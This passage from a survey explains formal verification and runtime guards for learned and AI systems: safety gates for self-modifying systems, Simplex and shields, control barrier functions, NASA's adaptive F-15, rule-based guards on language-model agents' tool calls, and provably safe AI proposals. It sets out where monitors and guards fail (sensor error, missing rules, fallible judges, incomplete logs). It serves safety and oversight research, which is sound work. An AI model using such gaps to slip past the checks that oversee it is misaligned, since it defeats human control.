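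The full search was also unusually slow in that row because it looked for every violation, found about 12,500 on average, and ran a second search for each suspicious state. The local tests raise only a single alarm. In the second row of the table, where the changes happened to cause no violations, a full check of plans of the same size took less than a second. The speedup would be closer to a hundred thousand if measured against that time. Gordon's more general incremental method, applied to the same widened conditions, still took 2,424 seconds, not a statistically significant improvement on the full search.

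The principle is sound, even if its benefit is smaller than the headline figure suggests, but it depends on changes being small and local. The method does not cover plans with random elements or time limits such as "within ten minutes", and it assumes one change at a time. It suits neural networks less well, because a single training step usually alters almost every weight and each weight can affect many outputs, so there is no small part to re-check.

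### Gates for systems that modify themselves

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) treats a change as a move from one point to another in the space of all possible weights. A *gate* accepts or rejects each proposed move. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the *n*th change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires

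$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

The first condition bounds the total risk. If a gate wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe changes, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 unsafe proposals is 63%. If its error rate on the *n*th proposal is instead 0.01/*n*², the chance that it ever accepts an unsafe change stays below 1.7%. The second condition excludes gates that stay safe by eventually rejecting every change.

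Consider first a gate that is a *classifier*, meaning that it computes some features of the changed system and predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from them. It accepts whenever the features fall in some region. If safe and unsafe changes can have similar features, shrinking the region to keep out the unsafe ones also keeps out safe ones. A standard inequality due to Hölder makes this exact:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad 0<\beta<1.$$

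The constant *C* is larger when the two groups are easier to tell apart. The exponent β can be close to 1 if the groups overlap enough.

Suppose the classifier gives each change a score, the scores of safe and unsafe changes each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and safe changes score 1 higher on average (a *separation* of 1). The inequality then holds with β = ¾ and *C* ≈ 4.5. If the error rate falls as 0.01/*n*², the bound on TPRₙ falls as 1/*n*^1.5, and its sum over all future steps is less than 0.4. The gate would therefore accept fewer than one change in total, on average, even if every proposed change were safe.

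Scrivens proves that the same conflict arises whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/*n*^p for some *p* above 1, provided the groups overlap enough. Some slower schedules, such as 1/(*n* ln²*n*), escape this theorem, so Scrivens also calculates what a classifier can achieve in a finite number of steps. With bell-curve scores and a separation of 1, the best possible classifier has

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\delta)+1\big),$$

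where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Take a million steps and a total risk budget of 1. The best policy is to spread the budget evenly, so δ is one in a million. The corresponding point on the curve is Φ⁻¹(10⁻⁶) ≈ −4.75. Adding 1 gives −3.75, and Φ(−3.75) is about 0.000087. Over a million steps this comes to about 87 accepted improvements, again counting as though every proposal were safe.

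The ceiling rises slowly with the number of steps, from about 9 after 100 steps to 33 after 10,000. It depends much more on how well the classifier separates the groups. With 500 steps and the same budget, the ceiling is 4.3 for a separation of 0.5 and 95 for a separation of 2.

### The verified ball

Scrivens contrasts classifiers with a gate that accepts a change only when it has a proof that the change is safe. If the proofs are sound, δₙ is always zero, so the gate can accept every change it proves safe and still meet the first condition.

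The example is a *ball verifier*. Start with a controller θ₀ that keeps a distance of at least *m* from every obstacle in a list of test scenarios. Suppose someone can prove a *Lipschitz constant* *L*, which means that moving the weights by a distance *s* shifts the robot's path by at most *Ls*. Then every controller closer to θ₀ than

$$r=\frac{m}{L}$$

avoids the obstacles too. The gate only has to measure the distance between two lists of weights. If a verifier of this type accepted half of a million safe changes, it would accept 500,000, compared with the classifier's 87.

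That comparison depends heavily on the assumption of overlap. In these models each controller is either safe or unsafe, so the two groups cannot overlap if the gate uses all the weights. They overlap when the classifier reduces the weights to a few features, since two controllers with the same features can differ in safety. The theorem therefore limits gates that use a lossy summary of the weights. The ball verifier is also a yes-or-no rule, but it avoids this limit because it uses the exact distance from a point already known to be safe. A classifier could also use that distance as a feature. Scrivens lists perfectly separable groups among the cases the theorem does not cover.

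The second condition is also weaker than "unbounded useful change" suggests, because it depends on the number of accepted changes, not on how much they achieve. A system could accept changes forever while staying inside one tiny ball and gaining almost nothing.

### What the experiments compare

The companion paper, Scrivens (2026), *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, includes tests on a 240-weight network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. All 18 classifiers failed to meet the two conditions. One that was never retrained accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another, retrained every 50 steps, soon rejected every change. A deep network that took all 240 weights as input classified its training examples perfectly but later accepted many unsafe changes.

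These results show that safety is hard to learn from a thousand examples. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because any gate with a constant error rate above zero fails the first condition.

The ball verifier accepted 500 out of 500 changes without an error, but those changes were 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged, and nearly any gate would have appeared reliable on changes that small. The classifiers judged random changes with a typical length of about 0.155, while the ball's radius was 0.0073. When Scrivens gave the ball verifier changes of the classifiers' size, it accepted none.

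To go further, the system has to leave the ball. Scrivens does this with *ball chaining*, which picks the best controller found inside the ball, runs the full safety test on it, and builds a new ball around it. The system is therefore re-verified after every few dozen changes instead of every one. In the obstacle task, ten balls improved performance by about 10%, compared with 3% for one ball. In one such run, the distance to the nearest obstacle shrank from 0.357 to 0.050, which left less and less room for the next ball.

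Chaining had a more serious problem on a simulated robot arm with obstacles. The gate made no errors in four of five runs, but in the fifth it accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. A sound gate never accepts an unsafe change, so at least one of the quantities used to calculate the radius must have been wrong. The most likely is *L*, which Scrivens estimated from random trials and multiplied by 2.5 for safety. Provable values of *L* exist for networks of up to 17,408 weights, but they make the balls much smaller. For the largest network, the radius is more than 700 times smaller than with the estimated *L*.

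For language models, Scrivens relies on estimates. One test uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a small trainable add-on of 147,456 weights. "Safe" here means only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stays below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes inside the ball passed, but so did 92 of 100 outside it.

The estimate of *L* came from 100 random directions, with a safety factor of 5. In a space of 147,456 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the steepest one. For small steps, the slope along it is typically about 1/384 of the steepest slope, and even the largest of 100 such slopes would usually be less than 1% of it. Training also follows slopes rather than moving in random directions. Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, where the formula would have given about 97. The cap leaves room for error in *L*, but because of it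 the experiment hardly tested the formula.

A larger experiment tracked 200 training steps of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The ball covered 158 of the steps. Each of the other 42 required a full safety test of ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed every one. When Scrivens used 50 prompts instead, the ball still covered about three-quarters of the steps, but the model failed 20 of the 49 full tests and was unsafe at the end. Scrivens describes the guarantee as independent of the choice of test, but the procedure as a whole did not keep the model safe in the 50-prompt case.

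### Accepting changes on statistical evidence

*Safe policy improvement* replaces a policy, or rule for choosing actions, only when the data show with a chosen level of confidence that the new one is good enough. This is a weaker requirement than proof. Related methods such as SafeOpt and StageOpt apply the same idea to exploration. They start from settings known to be safe and extend the safe region wherever a statistical model predicts safety with enough confidence. Scrivens points out that their guarantees are probabilistic and that the computation they require grows with the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the data multiplies it by eight.

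Such guarantees suit systems that nobody can model exactly, but the errors accumulate over repeated updates, even if the gate is 99% reliable each time. Keeping the total risk bounded requires ever stronger evidence for each update.

Scrivens built three simple gates in the style of existing safe-learning methods and gave them 200 changes to the obstacle-avoiding controller. When the gates judged each change from a few short trial runs, they let through between 17 and 54 unsafe changes. The worst gate, modelled on a technique called shielding, accepted all 200 proposals. With access to the full safety test, that gate and one other made no errors, but they had to run a complete check on every change. The third still accepted unsafe changes.

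Gordon, now Diana Spears, told MIRI that she had always found logic-based methods hard to scale up to complex real-world problems, and that over her career she had leaned more towards checking systems while they run. Researchers at NASA's Ames centre who followed up her work also checked systems while they ran, comparing their inputs and outputs with a reference model.

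## Proving a guard around the learned component

A runtime guard checks each action the learned component proposes, but not how the component chose it. If the guard can always overrule the learner in time, the safety proof doesn't need to cover the learner's weights. Nightly updates to a learned planner, for example, then don't invalidate the proof, because the guard stays the same.

The guard has to act while the robot can still stop. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 2 m/s, its brakes take *T* = 0.1 seconds to respond, and it then slows at *b* = 2 m/s². It needs

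$$vT + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 \text{ metres}.$$

This is the earlier acceleration rule with *A* set to zero. A guard that starts braking at least 1.2 metres from a person standing in the aisle stops the robot in time, whatever the planner's command.

If a wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 metres to stop, but the guard still brakes at 1.2 metres. The robot rolls 0.2 metres before the brakes respond, has 1 metre left, and reaches the person at √(4 − 2), or about 1.4 m/s. The proof assumed *b* = 2, so it does not cover this floor. Engineers could assume *b* = 1 everywhere, but then the robot would also have to brake 2.2 metres from people on a dry floor. In a busy aisle, it might then be stopped for most of the day.

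### The Simplex architecture

The best-known guard design is the *Simplex architecture*, developed by Lui Sha and his colleagues. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers and install updates on safety-critical systems while those systems were running. A complex controller, which can be a neural network, does the normal work. A simple safety controller can bring the system out of danger, often just by halting it, and a decision module chooses which controller is in charge.

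*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety rule. In some admissible states, a violation is already unavoidable, such as when a robot is half a metre from a person and moving towards them at 2 m/s. The decision module must therefore keep the system in a smaller set *R* of *recoverable* states, from which the safety controller can ensure that it never leaves *R*. For the warehouse robot, *R* contains the states that satisfy the braking invariant, *d* ≥ *v*²/2*b*.

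In every control cycle, the module checks whether the learner's command would leave the system in *R* at the end of the cycle. If so, it passes the command on, and if not, it switches to the safety controller. Either way the next state is in *R*, so by induction every later state is too, regardless of how the learner chooses its commands.

Finding *R* is the hard part. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a classic method that uses a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that falls whenever the safety controller is running. A common choice is *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *x* lists the state variables and *P* is a matrix of constants. The states with *V* below some value form an ellipsoid, which the system can't leave under the safety controller because *V* would have to rise. A fixed ellipsoid is of little use when the obstacles move. The cars in *An Empirical Analysis of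 the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) instead compute the region they could reach in the near future as they drive, and switch to the safety controller if it touches an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that the safety controller doesn't have to do the learner's job. A robot's safety controller, for example, may only brake. But an aircraft's safety controller can be too complicated to verify in advance when the sky is crowded. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that instead checks each escape route as it computes it and keeps the latest safe one in reserve. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the safety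 controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks steering groups of F-16s sometimes output unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably never collide.

In the traditional design, the safety controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, hand control back to the neural network when it is safe, and retrain the network in the meantime so that it makes fewer unsafe proposals. They tried this on a ground rover among obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas. To allow control to be handed back, the fallback controllers in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) must also return the system to its normal operating region by a deadline, without leaving the safe region on the way.

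The guarantee depends on the decision module and safety controller running correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three programs share a computer and it crashes, nothing brakes the robot.

### Shields computed from a specification

A *shield* also checks each action before it happens, but a program calculates the permitted actions from a specification and a finite model. (Scrivens's gate in the style of shielding judged whole updates to a controller, which is a different use of the idea.)

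Suppose the aisle consists of cells and the robot moves 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it, and then it moves that many cells. The calculation deletes hopeless states until none are left:

1. At speed 2 with no free cells ahead, even braking moves the robot one cell, into the obstacle. Delete this state, along with speed 3 with zero or one free cell.
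2. At speed 3 with two free cells, the robot can brake to speed 2 and use both cells. But this leaves it at speed 2 with no free cells, a state that step 1 deleted. Delete this one too.
3. Every remaining state has at least one action that leads to another remaining state, so the calculation ends.

The shield allows only actions that keep the robot within the remaining states. For example, it stops a robot travelling at speed 2 with five free cells ahead from accelerating, because the robot would reach speed 3 with two free cells left and crash two steps later. If people can move as well, the calculation deletes any state in which they could move in a way that leaves the robot no safe action. If it deletes the starting state, no shield exists for that specification.

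In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) notes that this method assumes that the shield can tell for certain which state the system is in, and that the model is finite or a suitable simplification. State explosion is a problem here, as in model checking.

### Control barrier functions

Distances and speeds vary continuously, and dividing them into cells is often impractical. A *control barrier function* *h* measures how much room the system has left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The guard requires

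$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small, so it never falls below zero.

For the robot, take *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*. If the robot accelerates at *u*, the margin changes at a rate of −*v* − *vu*/*b*, and the condition becomes

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

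With α = 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the robot may hold its speed 3 metres from a person but not accelerate. At 2 metres it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 1 metre it must brake fully. These figures leave out the 0.1-second delay, which needs an extra margin. Whenever the planner's command exceeds these limits, the guard substitutes the nearest permitted command. The Simplex guard would let the robot continue at full speed until the last safe moment to brake, then brake hard.

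Not every measure of room works. If *h* were simply the distance *d*, the robot could arrive at *h* = 0 at full speed, and no real brakes could satisfy the condition there. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, get around this by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, over and over during the flight. If the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere known to be safe, the current state is safe, and the smallest margin along the path serves as *h*. Their guard then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

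$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}.$$

λ is 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup has full control, and close to 0 far inside it, where the pilot hardly notices the guard.

They tested this system in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. A human pilot deliberately tried to break through an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a boundary line on the map, and asked for more *g* than the guard allowed. The aircraft completed all 14 test points and stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary. It bobbed gently when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

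The measured *g*-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a *g*. The engineers had enforced those limits only by capping the commanded *g*-force. In their simplified model the aircraft never overshoots a command, but the real one did, which is a mild version of the wet-floor problem.

Because the pilot was human, these flights tested the guard without a learned controller. The theorem covers both human and learned pilots, as long as their commands vary smoothly enough with the aircraft's state. Recent work with learned flight controllers has mostly been in simulation. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combines a learned controller with a conventional one and passes their commands through a filter that limits how far and how fast the control surfaces move. The combination gave the best overall trade-off when recovering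 a model F-18 from upsets, but its developers had not yet run it on flight hardware.

### NASA's adaptive F-15

Much earlier, in 2006, NASA engineers began testing three small neural networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, on a modified F-15. The networks learned in flight, changing their weights up to 80 times a second to reduce the difference between the aircraft's actual response and an ideal one. The aim was to keep a damaged aircraft flyable.

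Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, report that a Lyapunov proof guaranteed bounds on the tracking error and the network weights. The design drew on work by Rolf Rysdyk and Anthony Calise, who derive learning rules from this kind of analysis in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities* (2005). In such proofs, the Lyapunov function typically combines the tracking error with the error in the weights. The learning rule contains a term that pulls large weights back towards zero, and the analysis shows that the function decreases whenever its value gets too large.

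A bounded error can still be large enough to damage an aircraft. The proof also covered the network's equations but not its hardware, a single processor with no spare. NASA therefore put safety monitors in the aircraft's main flight computers, which could disconnect the network and return to conventional control.

One monitor disconnected the network when the *g*-force or another measurement crossed a fixed limit. During development, engineers inserted a fault that drove the network's pitch command hard in one direction. The monitor tripped at 6 *g*, but the limit didn't account for the aircraft's momentum, which carried the response to about 10.5 *g*. The engineers then built a "floating limiter", which monitored the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It allowed rapid changes within a moving window but stopped any sustained command in one direction, and it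 held the peak to about 2.3 *g*.

The evidence for the floating limiter came from testing. Engineers tuned it in a simulator and inserted the fault at half-second intervals through each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If a run exceeded 80% of the airframe's design load, they did not fly that test condition unless further analysis cleared it. The limiter also sometimes disconnected the network unnecessarily, almost as soon as the pilot engaged it.

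Other researchers tried to monitor the learning itself. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues used Lyapunov-like functions to detect when an F-15 network was becoming unstable as it learned. They also added a detector for unfamiliar data. They tested both methods only on simulated failures.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports mixed results from tests in which pilots flew in formation while software froze one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. Learning generally improved the pitch response, but one pilot encountered a side-to-side oscillation in two of the three failure settings, and the pilots' ratings did not consistently improve. The designers had made the neural network ignore errors below a threshold so that it wouldn't learn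 from noise. The roll errors stayed below that threshold throughout the oscillation, so the network never corrected it.

In a different set of flights, the engineers made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the *phase margin*, an angle that indicates how far a control loop is from sustained oscillation. At the most severe setting flown with learning, the network raised it from 17.4 to 46.3 degrees. But repeating a test manoeuvre kept changing the network's weights and pushed one to its programmed limit, and Bosworth warns that continued learning was eroding the stability margin at high frequencies. This is consistent with the proof, which guaranteed that the weights would stay bounded but not that they would settle. NASA later flew improved designs, which Burken, Hanson and colleagues compare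 in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*.

### A verified agent that makes the decisions

The computer scientist Michael Fisher thinks engineers rely too much on guards. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher (2021) calls it "far too popular" to build an autonomous system, let it act freely and use monitoring to flag bad behaviour. In Fisher's own design, the verified part makes the important decisions itself.

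That part is a *rational agent*, a small program of explicit rules about what the system believes, wants and intends. Learned components recognise patterns, feedback controllers handle movement, and planners in separate modules produce options from which the agent chooses. A model checker can confirm a property such as

$$\mathsf{G}\,\big(\mathsf{B}\,\textit{person in aisle} \rightarrow \neg\,\mathsf{I}\,\textit{enter aisle}\big),$$

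which means that whenever the robot believes there is a person in the aisle, it does not intend to enter. Properties of this kind cover the reasons for an action as well as the action. Fisher considers this necessary because nobody can list every hazard in an uncertain environment beforehand.

Verification takes a lot of computation, so the agent has to stay small. In MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher hopes that 1,000 rules, or even 100, in a good logical language could do what might otherwise take 100,000 nodes. Requirements that mix beliefs with time and probability are still difficult. For example, when someone asks the robot something, there should be at least an 80% probability that it believes it has received a request and intends to reply within 30 seconds.

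The property about the aisle holds even when the belief is false. If the learned distance estimator misses someone, the robot drives in, and the model checker's result is still correct. *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) addresses part of this problem by turning the assumptions behind a proof into runtime monitors. When an assumption fails, a monitor signals to the agent that its guarantee no longer applies, possibly before anything has gone wrong. The warehouse robot could measure its braking at every routine stop. If *b* had dropped to 1, the agent could limit the speed to about 1.45 m/s, at which a 1.2-metre guard is enough again.

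Sometimes the warning has to come even earlier. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone whose monitor checks only the current battery level. That monitor might detect a shortage too late for the drone to get home, so it also has to predict how much charge the rest of the mission will need.

### Formal rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, for example to send an email or move money. A guard can check each call against a set of rules before it runs. *FIRE* (2026) relates such rules to Sha's idea of a simple layer around an unreliable component.

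A rule in AgentSpec, one of these systems, consists of an event that triggers it, a condition to test and an action to take if the condition holds. A rule might require the user's approval before the agent deletes a file outside a given folder. Another system, Progent, restricts which tools the agent may use and how. *VIGIL* (2026) adds rules about order and history, such as a ban on sending emails after opening a confidential file. It turns each decision into one query to a constraint solver, which also identifies the offending call when the agent breaks a rule.

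Ray works out which rules a guard of this type can enforce, using the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. One rule caps the total transferred to each recipient per day. If the cap is $100 and the assistant has already sent someone $80 that day, the guard blocks a further transfer of $30 to that person. Such a guard can be sound and also *transparent*, which means it never interferes with a run that obeys the rules.

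Ray proves that a guard can achieve both only for safety properties, and only where it can compute whether the run so far is still acceptable. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property, so the result excludes it. When the assistant proposes a payment, the guard can't determine whether the confirmation will come. If it allows the payment, it can't take the money back, and if it blocks the payment, it may be interfering with an acceptable run.

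To enforce the rule "never email personal information to an unapproved address", a guard can easily check the address, but no formula identifies personal information. The guard therefore needs a judge that can be wrong, such as another language model. A stricter judge misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless emails. Ray shows that the information available to the judge limits how good this trade-off can be, and no wrapper around the judge can beat that limit. Calibrating the judge on known violations can bound how often it misses similar ones, but the only setting that meets the bound may be one that blocks every email.

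Several systems operate with this uncertainty. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes GuardAgent, in which a second agent writes code to check the first, and ShieldAgent, which converts policy documents into probabilistic rules. Their guarantees can be no better than the translation from ordinary language into code or rules.

Besides preventing harm, guards can raise the share of tasks an agent completes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found this effect with fixed checks on tool calls, which stopped the agent from silently corrupting data it needed later. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded runs from two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, through formal monitors. The monitors' usefulness depended as much on what the recordings contained as on what the rule language could express. For example, a monitor can't apply a rule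 against sending money to account numbers taken from strangers' emails if the log doesn't show where each number came from.

These systems are hard to rank. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* notes that AgentSpec, Progent, GuardAgent and ShieldAgent were each introduced with their own benchmark, so their scores can't be compared. Ray adds that blocking an action changes what the agent tries next, so recordings of unguarded runs may not predict how a guarded agent will behave.

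### Wrong sensing, missing rules and poor fallbacks

The warehouse guard gets the distance *d* only from its sensors. If they overestimate the distance to a person by 30 centimetres, the guard starts braking at a true distance of 0.9 metres, and on a dry floor the robot reaches the person at about 1.1 m/s. Engineers can give the guard its own simple sensor, such as a laser scanner, so that the guard's proof does not depend on the learned estimator. A scanner can be wrong too, but its errors are usually easier to bound than a neural network's.

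A guard also does nothing about harms outside its rules. During some of the VISTA flights, the aircraft lost speed rapidly while the guard was enforcing limits on altitude, position and *g*-force. Singletary and colleagues suggest also limiting the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the oncoming air. The warehouse robot could obey its stopping rule and still park in front of a fire exit. Adding rules helps with harms that somebody has thought of, but each new rule needs a proof that the fallback can satisfy it together with the others. An institution can also use records and penalties alongside guards.

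Some systems have no safe fallback. A warehouse robot can usually stop safely, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and an artificial pancreas can harm its user by withholding insulin or giving too much. For a language-model agent, Ray treats a blocked call as having no outside effect, which is enough for rules that only forbid things. But blocking the second of two linked transfers could leave an account short of money the agent had already promised to someone else.

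The fallback may also be weakest when the learner is most useful. NASA added learning to the F-15 to deal with damage that a fixed controller handles badly. If real damage were as severe as the simulated failures in the pitch tests, a guard that disconnected the network would leave the pilot with a less stable aircraft.

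## Proving safety against a model of the world

Under the most ambitious proposals for formal verification, an AI system would have to supply a proof that an action's consequences are acceptable before taking it, however it chose the action. A guard with a fixed list of rules would not be enough.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base their case in *Provably safe systems* on the fact that checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it takes enormous ingenuity. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof. An AI system can't get a false theorem past a correct checker, however intelligent it is. People could therefore act on a proof from a system they neither understand nor trust.

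### Hardware that refuses unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal starts from *proof-carrying code*, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a stated specification. George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s for fairly modest properties. Under the proposal, hardware would run only programs that carry such a proof. Physical devices would obey *provable contracts*, which are rules that a tamper-resistant chip checks before it lets the device act. Without a proof of safety, a DNA synthesiser would not run and a drone would not take off. AI systems could write the code and the proofs, but never the checker, and people would control the specifications.

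Tegmark and Omohundro expect large neural networks to be too messy to verify, so they would use them only to discover algorithms. AI tools would then rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code, to be deployed in place of the network. They argue that networks learn better than ordinary programs because training can use gradients to improve the weights, but that this advantage ends when training does. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge in this way.

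The warehouse robot's route planner seems a good candidate for conversion into readable code, since people already write route planners by hand. The distance estimator is harder to convert. People can recognise one another without being able to write down how, and a network's rules for recognising people may be too many and too irregular to turn into readable code.

Tegmark and Omohundro also call their approach the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful adversary may find.

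The lack of a proof doesn't show that a system has a flaw. If no proof exists, the theorem implies only that the property fails in *some* model of the axioms, which may not be the real world. Suppose the axioms specify only that the floor allows a braking deceleration between 1 and 2 m/s². They don't imply that the robot can stop from 2 m/s within 1.2 metres, but it will if the floor is always dry. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. Still, the argument gives a good reason not to rely on failed attempts to find a flaw if a much more capable adversary might look for one later.

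### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's 17 authors, as are Russell and Seshia. The AI system may still be a neural network that nobody can interpret, and the guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible. It has three components:

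- The *world model* predicts the effects of the system's output.
- The *safety specification* states which of those effects are acceptable. It should reflect society's view of acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The *verifier* produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Without a world model, engineers can only verify relations between inputs and outputs, such as "brake when the image contains this pattern". A world model lets them state requirements about outcomes, such as that no one gets hurt. The model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than can really occur.

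A made-up example shows how a plan passes through the three components. Suppose the learned planner proposes sending the warehouse robot down an aisle at 2 m/s. As before, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop on a dry floor and 2.2 metres on a wet one. According to the world model, the robot always detects people from at least 1.2 metres away. The floor is wet on at most 2% of trips, and somebody steps out between 1.2 and 2.2 metres ahead on at most 1%. The specification allows a collision on at most one trip in a thousand.

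A collision requires a wet floor and a person in that range on the same trip. If the two are independent, the probability is at most

$$0.02 \times 0.01 = 0.0002,$$

and the plan passes. But they may not be independent. Perhaps people cut through this aisle when cleaners have closed the next one. If nobody knows how the two events are related, the model has to allow for the possibility that they always coincide, and the bound rises to 0.01. The verifier then rejects the plan. The planner can try again at 1.45 m/s, which is slow enough for the wet floor. No collision is possible in the model, so the verifier issues a certificate and the robot sets off.

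Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle two types of uncertainty in this example: *Bayesian* uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and *Knightian* uncertainty, which doesn't, so the proof has to hold across a range of possibilities. They would treat human behaviour largely as Knightian, by specifying a set of things each person might do and requiring the plan to be safe whichever of these they do.

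They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Component | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
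| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: the intuitions of human judges; 2: ordinary language, as an AI system interprets it | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic in which neural networks stand for some human concepts; 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–5: increasingly thorough testing | 6–7: testing that would cover every input if it ran forever | 8: the same, with a known rate of progress; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: a proof short enough for people to check |

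Strong guarantees require a verifier of grade 8 or above, but a high grade for one component can't make up for a low grade in another. A grade 9 verifier with a grade 1 world model gives a rigorous theorem about a simulator that nobody understands. Grades can also vary within one system. For example, a robot's sensors can be modeled more strictly than the people around it.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

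Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to build such tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system's output through only with a mathematical safety guarantee. ARIA hoped to demonstrate this in areas such as energy grids and supply chains, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

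The plan has since changed a great deal. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann reports in the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million meant for that work now goes to tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely.

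ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The first-round projects, one of which models pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to completion. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, has made cybersecurity the initial focus. A funding call that closed in July 2026 was for teams to build verified security software and teams to attack it. The programme ends in late 2027.

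ARIA attributed these decisions to the pace of AI progress, so they are not evidence that the method fails on physical systems. But because of them, the programme will probably produce less evidence about the hardest part of the original idea. Cybersecurity has a successful precedent. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified components including the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter.

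### Code that AI writes and proves

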